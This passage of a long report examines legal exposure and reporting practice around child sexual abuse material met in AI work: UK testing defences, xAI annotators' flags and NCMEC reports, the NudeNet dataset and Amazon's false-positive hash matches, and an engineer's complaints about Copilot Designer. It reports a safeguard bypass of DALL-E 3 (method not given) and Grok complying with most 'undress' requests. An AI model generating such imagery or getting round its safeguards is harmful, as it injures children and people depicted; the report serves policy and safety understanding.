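A different part of the Act could eventually address this. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers extend duties in the Online Safety Act 2023 to AI services, including those to assess the risk of illegal content and to report child sexual exploitation. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have produced draft regulations by then. In November 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, proposed tougher rules for online platforms on AI-generated and other CSAM, with fines of up to 10 per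 cent of global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). The defence for testers does not depend on those proposals.

### What is in force

Sections 111 and 112 came into force across the United Kingdom on 29 June 2026, but they only give ministers a power to make regulations. Before anyone has a defence, a minister must put draft regulations to Parliament, both Houses must approve them, and the minister must then authorise a tester.

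No regulations or authorisations appear to have been announced by December 2026. Regulations would be hard to miss, because Parliament has to vote on them. Section 111 does not require ministers to publish an authorisation, so one could attract less attention, but ministers cannot grant one under this scheme until the regulations exist. Developers without a written authorisation should therefore assume that they have no testing defence.

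Section 72 creates a new offence of making or possessing a child sexual abuse image generator. The offence was not in force when the official online text was revised in late August, but ministers can bring it into force on any day they choose, so its status may have changed since. It would carry up to five years in prison. It has its own defences, including one for people who receive a generator without asking for it and do not keep it for an unreasonable time.

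### What protects someone who was not looking

The older law covers AI images because a 1994 amendment added "pseudo-photographs" to the 1978 Act. The lawyer Vicky Lankester says in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that it does not matter whether the picture shows an actual child. The argument that partly succeeded for Steven Anderegg in the United States would therefore not help a defendant in England.

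Section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes it an offence to possess such an image. A defendant has a defence if he can prove any one of the following:

- He had a legitimate reason for having the image.
- He had not seen it, and neither knew nor had cause to suspect that it was indecent.
- Somebody sent it to him without his asking, and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers making, showing and distributing these images, as well as possessing them to show or distribute them. The Act has versions of the first two defences but not the third, and neither applies to making images. None of these defences depends on having fewer than three images, as the American one does.

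"Legitimate reason" is the most useful of the three to a tester and the hardest to predict. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the case of a university lecturer who claimed to be doing research, the High Court held that whether a reason is legitimate is a question of fact in each case, and that courts may be sceptical of such claims. A tester who holds an image for an hour while arranging for the police to collect it has a much stronger claim to a legitimate reason than one who keeps a folder of images for a future paper.

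A tester loses the defence of not knowing once he looks at the picture, and may lose it sooner. If a classifier has flagged a batch of files as likely CSAM, he has cause to suspect them even if he never opens one. He will then need a legitimate reason for having them.

The third defence works well for an evaluator who receives a folder of test pictures from a client and finds CSAM among them. It fits less well when a model generates the picture. It is less clear that a model "sends" a picture to the person who prompted it, and that person did ask for a picture, though not for that one. Neither Act defines an unreasonable time.

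Generating an image is a form of making it, and there is no defence for making, but the courts have limited the offence itself. In *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that making must be a deliberate act by someone who knows that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. An innocent prompt that unexpectedly produces such an image does not meet that test.

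The Internet Watch Foundation, in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), warned that people testing AI products could commit an offence if they "inadvertently created criminal imagery". The warning is accurate for someone who probes a model for CSAM knowing that it may well produce it, but it overstates the risk for someone whose test has nothing to do with sexual content.

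The law on fake intimate images of adults also depends on intention. Mondaq's *AI‑Generated Indecent Images* explains that intentionally creating one without the person's consent has been an offence since February 2026. An evaluator whose harmless prompt produces a nude picture of a recognisable politician has not committed this offence, but could commit a separate one by sharing the picture.

### Two evaluators in London

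Suppose the regulations now exist, and Ruth and Owen test the same image generator for different companies. Ruth's company is authorised, and she is testing whether the generator will produce CSAM. Owen's company is not authorised, and he is checking whether the generator can spell words on shop signs.

Ruth's prompts produce sixty illegal images. The defence would cover her for making and keeping them, and for showing them to a colleague if the conditions allow it. She must follow those conditions closely, such as those on where she stores the files and when she deletes them. She should not send the images to her company's office in California, because a British authorisation is no defence to a US federal charge.

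The following week Ruth helps test how well the generator draws hands, and it produces another illegal image. This test serves neither purpose in section 111, so her authorisation probably does not cover it. She would have to rely on the older defences, although her company should at least have a secure procedure for such images.

Owen asks for a bakery with a sign in the window and gets a picture that appears to show the abuse of a child. He has not committed the offence of making it, because he had no reason to expect it. Now that he has seen it, he needs a legitimate reason for having it. He should stop the run, block access and report the picture straight away, and write down when he does each. This record could later help him prove that he kept the picture no longer than he needed to.

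If Owen takes a screenshot for his bug report, he deliberately makes a second copy of an image he knows is illegal. The 1978 Act has an exception for copies that are necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but he would struggle to show that the screenshot was necessary because he could describe the fault in words. If he emails it to his manager, he also distributes it, and would need a legitimate reason for doing so.

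A prosecution under either of the older Acts needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who would have little reason to pursue an evaluator who reported one picture within minutes. Owen's position would be much weaker if, before reporting it, he ran the bakery prompt another twenty times to see how often the fault occurred, because he would know that an illegal image was a likely result and would have no authorisation to make one.

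## xAI: annotators who met illegal content in routine work

Ruth and Owen, the two evaluators in London, wrote their own prompts, but annotators review whatever arrives in their queue. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (SpaceXAI since July 2026), the queue included conversations between the public and the company's chatbot, Grok. In some of them, users had asked Grok for sexual images of children.

Business Insider (2025) interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers for an investigation published in September 2025. According to a summary by the news site Storyboard18, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025), twelve of them described large amounts of sexually explicit material, including requests for AI-generated CSAM. Fewer may have seen actual CSAM. These figures don't give a rate for the whole company, because people with disturbing experiences had more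 reason to talk to a reporter.

Many of the explicit conversations came up in Project Rabbit, a programme to make Grok better at conversation. Workers transcribed users' chats, and one described the job as listening to "audio porn". Staff also had to read semi-pornographic scripts, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’*. They reviewed hundreds of explicit images, videos and audio files to refine the model.

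Workers transcribing adult conversations on Project Rabbit expected explicit content, but a request for sexual images of a child was an incidental finding. xAI could anticipate such requests. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit* (2025) reports that many workers had signed agreements acknowledging that they might see disturbing content. These agreements covered general annotation as well as adult projects, because explicit requests could turn up in any project.

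### Requests and outputs

Much of what the workers described consisted of users' requests to Grok for pornographic images of children or for stories that put children in sexual situations. Workers said Grok also produced such material "on rare occasions", in Storyboard18's words, but there is no published count.

Requests and outputs need different responses. If Grok produces an illegal image, the company has a fault to fix and a file that very few people may lawfully handle. If a user asks for such an image and Grok refuses, there may be no illegal image, but someone wanted one and may have uploaded a photograph of a real child. Companies also report failed attempts. For 2025, NCMEC's *Generative AI* lists over 30,000 reports of users who tried to generate CSAM by uploading a file and typing a prompt, and over 7,000 of users who generated or possessed it.

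Written stories are harder to classify. The federal definition of CSAM covers only visual material, so it excludes sexual stories about children, but a user who asks for one may still be a danger to children.

xAI's product choices made the annotators' judgements harder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta prohibited sexual requests at the time, according to Storyboard18, so an annotator there could flag anything sexual without deciding how old anyone looked. Grok had a "spicy" setting for images and video, so xAI's annotators had to tell permitted pictures of young adults from illegal ones of teenagers. Fallon McNulty of NCMEC made a related point to Business Insider, which Tangermann, in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, quotes: a model that allows nudity is "much more nuanced" than one with hard rules, and its developer needs very strong measures to keep children out of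 the results.

### Flag, quarantine, tell a manager

xAI instructed workers to flag CSAM and other illegal content in an internal system, so that the company could quarantine it and keep it out of future training data. More recently, according to Storyboard18, it also required them to tell a manager.

A flag lets the annotator report the item without taking a screenshot or asking a colleague for a second opinion, which is a clear improvement on the shared spreadsheet and bug channel available to the engineer with the captions. But each flag covers only one item, so if Grok is producing the same kind of image all week, the company will notice only if somebody counts the flags.

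Quarantine keeps the material out of the next model's training data, but it does not change the model already in use or stop the user who made the request from trying again. The company also still holds the file, and if it does not report the image, it cannot count on the protection that US law gives providers for storing what they report.

A flag is less likely to go unread if the annotator also tells a manager, because a particular person then knows about it. The annotator should still describe the item rather than show it, and the manager needs time to act. Tangermann reports that xAI laid off 500 workers in September 2025, including people in charge of data annotation.

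None of these steps involves reporting to anyone outside the company. A flag from an employee who has looked at the image probably gives xAI the actual knowledge that triggers its duty to report. In Storyboard18's account, though, the workers' instructions go no further than the manager. Someone more senior may have passed flagged items to NCMEC, but an annotator who heard nothing more could not have known whether that happened.

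### What xAI sent to NCMEC

According to Tangermann, NCMEC said that xAI filed no reports for 2024. NCMEC received 67,000 reports involving generative AI that year. If xAI's staff came across any suspected CSAM in 2024, the company had no working process for reporting flagged content outside the company. The lack of reports does not prove that anyone ignored a flag, because the workers' accounts may mostly concern 2025.

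In 2025 xAI filed more than 135,000 reports. NCMEC told the US Senate that over 90 per cent were at first "inactionable" for police because they contained too little information about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). NCMEC staff raised the problem at xAI's headquarters and eventually had to go to X Corp., the affiliated company that runs the social network X. After X Corp. intervened, xAI resubmitted all its past reports with more detail.

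xAI's own account is more flattering. Fernández (2026), who handles government affairs for the company in the Americas, wrote to the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, on 22 April. He says that xAI "promptly" arranged a meeting when NCMEC gave it feedback in late 2025, and that by 10 January 2026 it had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. He does not mention X Corp. The two accounts of the resubmission may be compatible, since several reports can concern the same user.

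Fernández also says that xAI rebuilt its reporting tools, so every report in 2026 includes fuller data, and that it now adds IP addresses. By the date of his letter, xAI had filed another 127,000 reports, at about three times the daily rate of 2025. The increase could come from more abuse, better detection or both.

In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that xAI's reports had improved. They now include account details, a location in most cases and, where relevant, the prompt, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). The committee credits Grassley's inquiry, which opened in April, but Fernández says xAI had resubmitted its old reports three months earlier.

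A lawsuit casts doubt on this steady improvement. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that a woman in Wyoming alleges her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her, taken when she was about 11. According to the complaint, xAI sent NCMEC a single tip about her, in February, without the images, and failed to supply the stepfather's IP address even after officials had asked for it several times. xAI did not respond to a request for comment. If the allegations are true, they are hard to reconcile with what Fernández told the Senate about reports in 2026.

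NCMEC said in March that many companies omit useful information from their reports because the law does not require it. So even if an annotator flags a dangerous user and the company reports him, the report might not contain enough information for the police to find him.

It is still unclear how many of xAI's reports began with an annotator. Fernández mentions detection technology and the monitoring of public conversations with Grok, but not flags from staff, and the totals do not count staff-flagged reports separately.

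### The waiver and the warnings

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Washington Post, early 2026) that in spring 2025 xAI asked employees on its human data team to sign a waiver with a warning that their work would involve violent and sexual content that "may be disturbing, traumatising, and/or cause you psychological stress". The team oversaw the hundreds of "AI tutors" who labelled Grok's outputs. Human resources later sent the team a note telling them to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material.

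Agreeing to label adult pornography does not mean agreeing to view child sexual abuse material, and the wording the Post quotes does not mention illegal content. Signing the agreement also would not make it lawful to keep an illegal image.

xAI had originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had relaxed this rule. The old rule must also have spared workers some exposure, though skipping an item does not report it, so staff would still have needed to flag anything illegal.

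The most serious warnings in the article came from safety teams at X, who repeatedly told management in meetings and messages that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. X usually found CSAM by comparing pictures with a database of known illegal images, but a newly edited picture would not automatically match any of them. The safety teams also had trouble working out which team at xAI to contact.

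In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X for anyone with an account. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimates that Grok generated 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children in the 11 days from 29 December. "Sexualised" is broader than the legal definition of CSAM, so some of these images may have been lawful. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok, and that users might sometimes get unexpected results by hacking its prompts. X and xAI did not respond to the Post's requests for comment.

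Much of the account of xAI's internal conduct depends on people the Post does not name:

| Claim | Basis in the article |
|---|---|
| xAI asked staff to sign the waiver | A copy of the waiver and two former employees |
| xAI at first told staff to skip sexual material | Three unnamed people |
| It had changed this rule by summer 2025 | Two unnamed people |
| Grok complied with about 90 per cent of requests to "undress" someone | One unnamed worker's estimate |
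| Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management | Two unnamed people |
| Those teams struggled to find the right contact at xAI | Two unnamed people |
| xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025 | Two unnamed people |

Several of these claims could come from the same two people. The events in December make the warnings easier to believe, but the Post quotes none of the messages, and it is unclear what management replied.

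The worker who gave the 90 per cent estimate was labelling pictures from Grok's image generator and had often seen such requests since the spring. Unlike a single illegal picture, this finding concerned how the product behaved. Quarantining each picture would have kept it out of training but would not have stopped Grok from undressing people. Somebody with authority over the product needed to hear about the pattern, and with two or three people on the AI safety team, it may not have been obvious who that was. After the scandal, xAI advertised more safety jobs, including one for a manager to deal with law enforcement.

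### What exposure does to workers

Some of the workers who spoke to Business Insider said they left because of psychological strain. One said the material "actually made me sick" and was shocked by how many people were looking for it. Others felt they were eavesdropping on users who did not realise anyone was listening. According to Herald Business, The Information reported, citing two former employees, that some engineers were also disturbed to see Grok make pornography from photographs of real people.

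These individual accounts cannot show how common such harm is. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should treat red teamers' mental health as a workplace safety issue. The paper reports no new measurements. It draws on existing research to compare red teaming with the work of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators.

In a survey of 188 content moderators by Spence and colleagues, 93.1 per cent had moderate to severe distress. Moderators who saw distressing content more often also reported more lasting distress. This fits what xAI's workers described, though other pressures of the job may have caused some of the moderators' distress.

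Pendse and colleagues think that red teaming carries an additional risk because testers help create the harmful material. A tester may spend hours writing as a white supremacist to find out whether a model will produce similar content. This can cause "moral injury", the guilt and shame that follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. Interviews and press accounts describe red teamers with nightmares, intrusive thoughts and persistent guilt.

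Knowing that the other party is artificial does not fully prevent distress. In one experiment that Pendse and colleagues cite, volunteers gave electric shocks to a virtual learner they knew was not real, and still showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker when the learner communicated only by text. But red teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks, so the work does not harm everyone who does it.

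Labeling pictures is close to content moderation. The xAI staff who read sexual scripts had a more active role, closer to acting. Annotators of user conversations also have a burden that red teamers don't, because they know that a real person made the request and may make it again.

More frequent exposure is linked to greater distress, which is a good reason to limit how much of this material any one person sees and to assign no more reviewers to each flagged item than the decision needs. OpenAI's guidance on outside red teaming recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. A waiver like xAI's could contribute to informed consent if workers were free to refuse it, but it does not replace counselling or time away from the material.

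Employment terms affect whether workers can get help. Many moderators and red teamers are not regular employees of the company they work for and may have no health benefits, so support limited to permanent staff will not reach them. Confidentiality agreements can also discourage people from talking about what they saw. Companies can at least make clear that these agreements do not prevent anyone from speaking to a therapist. Legal protection for staff who go to the authorities is a separate matter.

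Pendse and colleagues note that most moderators never see the good their work does. A company could tell an annotator that it had reported the user she flagged, without showing her the material again. This may not reduce her distress, but she would know that her flag had led to action.

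## NudeNet and Amazon: illegal images found in datasets

An annotator at xAI who found an illegal image could flag it and tell a manager. Mark Russo, an independent app developer, had no such channel, and learned that he was holding abuse images when Google suspended his account. Amazon, which had the staff and tools to screen its data, reported more than a million suspect files to NCMEC in 2025. Nearly all of those reports were wrong, and they badly distorted the national figures on AI and child abuse.

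### One developer and a folder of test pictures

Russo was building an app that detects nude pictures on the user's own device, to keep them private. He tested it with NudeNet, a public collection of more than 700,000 images that several academic papers on content moderation cite. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, he unzipped the collection into his Google Drive, and Google soon suspended his account. Google told him that the account held content involving the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child.

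On 31 July 2025 Russo lost his Gmail address of 14 years, along with the Google services that ran his apps and their advertising. He appealed the same day, explaining that the pictures came from NudeNet. Google rejected this appeal and a second one. Russo also contacted NCMEC and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's national tipline. The charity examined the dataset, found abuse images and sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, a site where researchers share data. The site then took the images down.

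Despite the article's headline, Russo did not find the images himself. Google's scanner found them, and he worked out where they had come from.

Russo is the only source for the claims that he believed NudeNet to be a reputable dataset of adults and that the loss of his accounts was "devastating" for his business. Other sources support the main events. The charity's director of technology, Lloyd Richardson, had told 404 Media about a tip from an individual before Russo came forward as the person who sent it. Google confirmed that it had detected CSAM in the account, and conceded that its review "should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious". It restored the account only after 404 Media asked about the case for a December article, about four months after the suspension.

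The scan seems to have worked. Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* explains that the company uses confirmed abuse images to find identical or similar uploads. A match cannot show why somebody has a file. Russo explained this in the appeal, and a reviewer could have checked the explanation by looking up the dataset. Google presumably also sent NCMEC a report naming Russo as the user.

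### What NudeNet contained

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 images, or about one in every thousand, are known or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful to minors. More than 120 of them show identified or known victims. The true number could be higher, because the charity did not search for abuse images it had never seen before.

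The dataset had been on Academic Torrents since June 2019. The charity found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. This difference matters when checking old projects, because a team that used the dataset may still have the images on a server, even though one that used only the classifier may never have had them.

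According to 404 Media, nobody else is known to have reported NudeNet to an organisation that then investigated it. Other users may never have seen the images, because a researcher can run 700,000 files through a program without opening any of them.

The removal notice stopped downloads from one site but did not affect copies that people already had. A university group with an old copy now has good reason to suspect that it contains illegal images. The group should block access to the folder and take legal advice before anyone opens, copies or deletes it. Above all, nobody should browse the folder looking for illegal images. The American defence for people with one or two images would not cover several hundred.

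### Hash matching and who can use it

Russo could hardly have checked the dataset by eye. At one picture a second, 700,000 pictures would take 194 hours, and he would have been deliberately searching for CSAM. Companies use hash matching instead. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. If a file's hash is on a list of hashes from known abuse images, the file is probably one of them. A company can run this check without having a collection of the images.

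The simplest kind of hash finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, changes only slightly when somebody resizes or recompresses the picture. The scanner therefore looks for codes that are close to each other, and flags a file x when

d(h(x), kᵢ) ≤ τ

for at least one code kᵢ on the list. Here h(x) is the file's own code, d is the distance between the two codes, and τ is the threshold that the company chooses. A higher threshold catches more altered copies of known images, but it also catches more innocent pictures that happen to have a similar code.

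NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list NCMEC shares with technology companies. At the end of 2025 the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it. More than 2,000 companies were registered to send NCMEC reports, so most of them were not using the list. NCMEC offers it to online service providers, so someone testing an app alone would struggle to qualify.

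Restricting these lists makes sense, because an offender who had one could find out which of his files a scanner would miss. The restriction is still hard on small developers. They can look for a commercial tool, such as the Safer scanner that Thorn sells to businesses through Amazon's cloud marketplace, but a developer who thinks he has downloaded an academic dataset of adults has little reason to buy one.

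A hash list would not have identified all 680 images, since some were only suspected abuse images and may not have been on any list. But one match would have been enough for Russo to know to stop using the dataset.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection wants distributors and users of datasets to take steps to keep abuse images out, if necessary with help from organisations that can verify such images. It also wants distributors to give users a way to report what they find, and university ethics boards to ask where a project's data came from. Distributors seem the best place to start, because one check before NudeNet went online in 2019 would have protected everybody who later downloaded it, including those with no access to a hash list.

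### Amazon's million reports

Large companies collect the same kind of material when they copy huge amounts of the public web. In 2023, Stanford researchers found more than a thousand abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. David Rust-Smith of Thorn told Bloomberg that if you "hoover up a ton of the Internet", you are going to get CSAM. Bloomberg's investigation, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), revealed how much suspected material Amazon had reported.

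Amazon checked its training data against hashes of known abuse images, removed the matches before training, and reported them to NCMEC. A spokesperson said that the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, and that this produced "a high percentage of false positives". The spokesperson added that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material.

Three months later, Amazon (2026) said in a letter to Senator Grassley that it had reported 1,098,047 images and videos as suspected CSAM in 2025. Human reviewers confirmed only 4,376 of them, about one in 250, and Amazon withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports.

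The scanner could have made these errors and still been right nearly all the time. In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon says it scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged fewer than 6 innocent items in every 10,000. But confirmed CSAM made up at most about one item in 450,000, so false matches still greatly outnumbered real ones.

A loose threshold is reasonable for cleaning training data, because a company with billions of pictures loses very little by discarding a million harmless ones, but it's a bad way to decide what to report. Amazon could have removed everything its scanner flagged and reported only the files that passed a stricter check. It already worked this way at Amazon Photos, its picture storage service, where people check each match. Amazon reported 21,437 images from that service in the same year.

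### What NCMEC could not do with them

Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon had given "very little to almost no information" about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. NCMEC could not trace the source or ask a website to take the images down. It told Amazon that the reports were "inactionable".

In January 2026, NCMEC told Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford policy fellow, that the reports did not include the files or their hash values, according to an update to her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Without these, NCMEC could not have picked out the 4,376 real images from the million false matches. NCMEC also told her that it had only just learned about the false positives.

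In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said in its defence that when it set up a separate reporting channel in 2024, it warned NCMEC that the reports would lack enough information to act on because the data came from third parties. The separate channel was meant to keep these reports from diluting Amazon's others, which was sensible, but it didn't make the new reports more useful.

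The company also said in January that it did not have the data for an actionable report. By April it had found web addresses for confirmed images "where available" and passed them to NCMEC, so at least some of the missing information could be recovered. The lack of detail may have been partly a design choice. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an Amazon representative had told NCMEC that the systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user.

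NCMEC has its own interests because it wants better reports, and Amazon helps fund it and has a seat on its board. It still criticised Amazon publicly. Its central complaint, that the reports were not actionable, is easy to verify because Amazon agreed with it.

Other companies scan their training data too. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found and reported potential CSAM. Meta said it would report any it found, but would not say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data besides Amazon's. Two months earlier, an NCMEC official had described the other companies' reports as "a handful", which now looks too low.

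### What the "Generative AI" total counted

NCMEC's form for companies has a "Generative AI" checkbox. According to the instructions, it marks a file believed to be AI-generated, but companies also tick it for other reasons. The total number of reports with the box ticked included Amazon's reports of suspected photographs of real children.

That total rose from 4,700 reports in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. In July 2025 the New York Times reported a total of 485,000 for the first half of that year, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports. When Bloomberg's investigation came out, Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78 per cent of the 485,000 involved no AI-generated CSAM.

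She wrote to NCMEC the same day, pointing out that the checkbox could mean a new AI-generated image, a known image found in training data, a written request for CSAM, or an attempt to upload an abuse image as part of a prompt. Companies can specify which in a free-text box, but one that files hundreds of thousands of automated reports may not do so. A press release for a Senate bill had already repeated the misunderstanding, citing the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

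NCMEC replied that its update of the CyberTipline was still at an early stage, and that a better form would not help if companies left it mostly empty. Both sides have a point. Amazon could have explained its reports in two sentences, and a separate checkbox for training data would have prevented the reports from being miscounted even if Amazon had explained nothing.

The correction was slow to spread. MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material In AI Training Data* describes Bloomberg's findings but still calls the 485,000 reports "AI-generated child sexual abuse material". In a March letter to NCMEC, Grassley (2026) cited a slightly different total for the same six months, 440,419, just after saying that AI-related cases were "skyrocketing".

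For the whole of 2025 the total was 1.5 million. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now divides it up:

| What the reports concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Suspected CSAM in Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in other companies' training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users who tried to generate it by uploading a file and typing a prompt | Over 30,000 |
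| Users who used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no prompt included | Over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation involving AI, such as abusive chats | Over 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | Over 133,000 |

Without the reports Amazon withdrew, the total would be roughly 400,000. The 2024 figure of 67,000 may need a similar correction. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year, and if it ticked the same box on all of them, they made up nearly half of that figure.

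The later breakdown suggests that Pfefferkorn was too optimistic in concluding in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM and that reports of it were "very low-volume". More than 182,000 reports concerned users who possessed, generated or tried to generate such material, well over twice the 2024 total for all AI-related reports. Some of that rise may come from companies reporting more, but it is hard to call the number low.

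Companies also fail to label material that AI did generate. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the reports they received, while companies had marked just over 11,000 as AI-generated. Counts based on companies' labels can therefore be far too high for one kind of material and far too low for another.

### What a useful report contains

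NCMEC sorts reports into "referrals", which give police enough information to act on, and "informational" reports, which lack detail or concern images that companies have already reported many times. A company that finds an image in web data may have no user to name, but it can still provide three things that Amazon's reports lacked.

The most valuable detail in a report is the image's source. With a web address, NCMEC can ask the site's host to remove the image, even if nobody identifies the person who posted it. The report should say when the company collected the file and, if known, whether it is still online. Engineers have to make sure that the program that downloads pictures also saves their addresses, or the company won't be able to report them. Someone who finds an image in a bought or borrowed dataset can give the dataset's name, version and origin, and the name of the file.

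NCMEC can use the context to tell what kind of case it has. A report should say whether the file came from training data, a user's upload or a model's output, and whether it seems to be a photograph or AI-generated. The Tech Coalition's red-teaming template gives this context for images that a model produces in a test. Context would also have helped in Russo's case, where the matches were scattered through a public research dataset of 700,000 pictures. It would have given an investigator an obvious place to start, though it would not have proved innocence, because an abuser could hide images in such a dataset.

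Finally, the report should include whether a person viewed the file. If nobody did, NCMEC needs to know how the scanner made the match and how loose its threshold was. A person can catch a false match that software misses, but viewing the files is hard on the reviewer, and Amazon's review of more than a million reports must have required people to view a great many. A stricter automatic check before human review would leave fewer files for people to see. A developer in Russo's position should not open files to improve a report, because he has neither the training nor the legal protection of a company's review team. He can state in the report that he has not viewed them.

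By August 2026 Amazon had changed its process, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. People now confirm matches from the public web before the company reports them, and the reports include the file, its name, its source URL and some context.

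## Copilot Designer: an engineer's reports to Microsoft and OpenAI

Federal law directs American companies to report child sexual abuse images they find to NCMEC, but there is no equivalent recipient for reports of harmful images that are legal. Shane Jones, a software engineer at Microsoft, found many such images in the output of the company's image generator, Copilot Designer. Microsoft ran the product, but OpenAI had built the model behind it, DALL-E 3. Jones spent three months trying to find someone at either company who would take charge of the problem.

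### From a bug report to the board

Jones worked on AI products for Microsoft's retail customers, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2024), but Copilot Designer was not one of his projects. He tested it voluntarily in his spare time (The Decoder, *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator*, 2024).

Around the start of December 2023, he found a way past some of DALL-E 3's safeguards, which let him make violent images. On 1 December he told his managers, who asked him to report the problem through Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. He got a reply the same day and later shared it with the news site GeekWire. The person handling the report wrote that the team watched for cyber threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts, and that this problem did not seem to affect either. They suggested he try OpenAI's website, and closed the case.

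Jones sent the details through OpenAI's website on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3, both in OpenAI's products and in the service that lets other companies use the model. Microsoft had an observer on that board, so he told his managers about the letter. His own manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would email an explanation. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones (2024) says he deleted it "reluctantly". He asked for the explanation repeatedly over the next month but never received one.

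Jones had given OpenAI only five days to reply, whereas security researchers often give a company 90 days before they publish a flaw. But they wait mainly to keep attackers from using the flaw before the company fixes it, and Jones's letter did not describe his technique. Microsoft's lawyers may have had another reason for wanting the letter removed, but they did not tell him what it was.

In late January 2024, explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members often used Microsoft Designer, which also relied on OpenAI's technology. On 30 January Jones wrote to Washington state's attorney general and three members of Congress. He asked for a government system for reporting and tracking AI risks, with protection for employees who used it. Several legislatures have since acted on this subject.

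In February he met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. He called for Copilot Designer's temporary withdrawal in a long post on an internal Microsoft forum, and the post received more than 70,000 views. He also met the senior managers responsible for the product, but it stayed on sale.

On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator. He told it that Microsoft had refused to withdraw the product, and had then failed to add warnings or change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". The same day he asked a committee of Microsoft's board for independent investigations of the deleted letter, the marketing of the product and the company's system for reporting AI problems. He included a link to more than 200 images.

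### Harmful pictures from harmless prompts

Jones's first report concerned a bypass, meaning a technique for getting around safeguards. By February he was writing mostly about ordinary prompts:

| What the user typed | What Copilot Designer produced |
|---|---|
| "car accident" | A woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car, and women in lingerie sitting on the bonnet |
| "pro choice" | A demon about to eat an infant, and Darth Vader beside mutated infants |
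| "teenagers playing assassins" with assault rifles | Children holding photorealistic rifles |

According to IT Brew's *Microsoft AI engineer raises concerns over image generation tech*, the broadcaster CNBC confirmed the "pro choice" images. The last prompt is a borderline case, since the user asks for teenagers with guns but does nothing to evade a filter.

The image produced by the prompt "car accident" is stronger evidence of a defect in the product than anything Jones obtained with the bypass. Someone who uses a bypass is usually trying to get forbidden material, so the company can reply that the user broke its rules and can suspend the account. How bad the flaw is then depends on how much skill and effort the bypass needs. Someone who types "car accident" has broken no rule and may be a child making a poster about road safety, so suspending the account would not fix anything.

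Harmless prompts are also easier to check, because anyone could type two words into Copilot Designer. Jones had not published his bypass, so nobody outside the companies could test it. For Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*, Avram Piltch entered "Jewish boss" several times, and nearly all the results were antisemitic stereotypes, including a man with pointed ears and an evil grin. When he typed "video game plumber", he got copyrighted characters he hadn't asked for.

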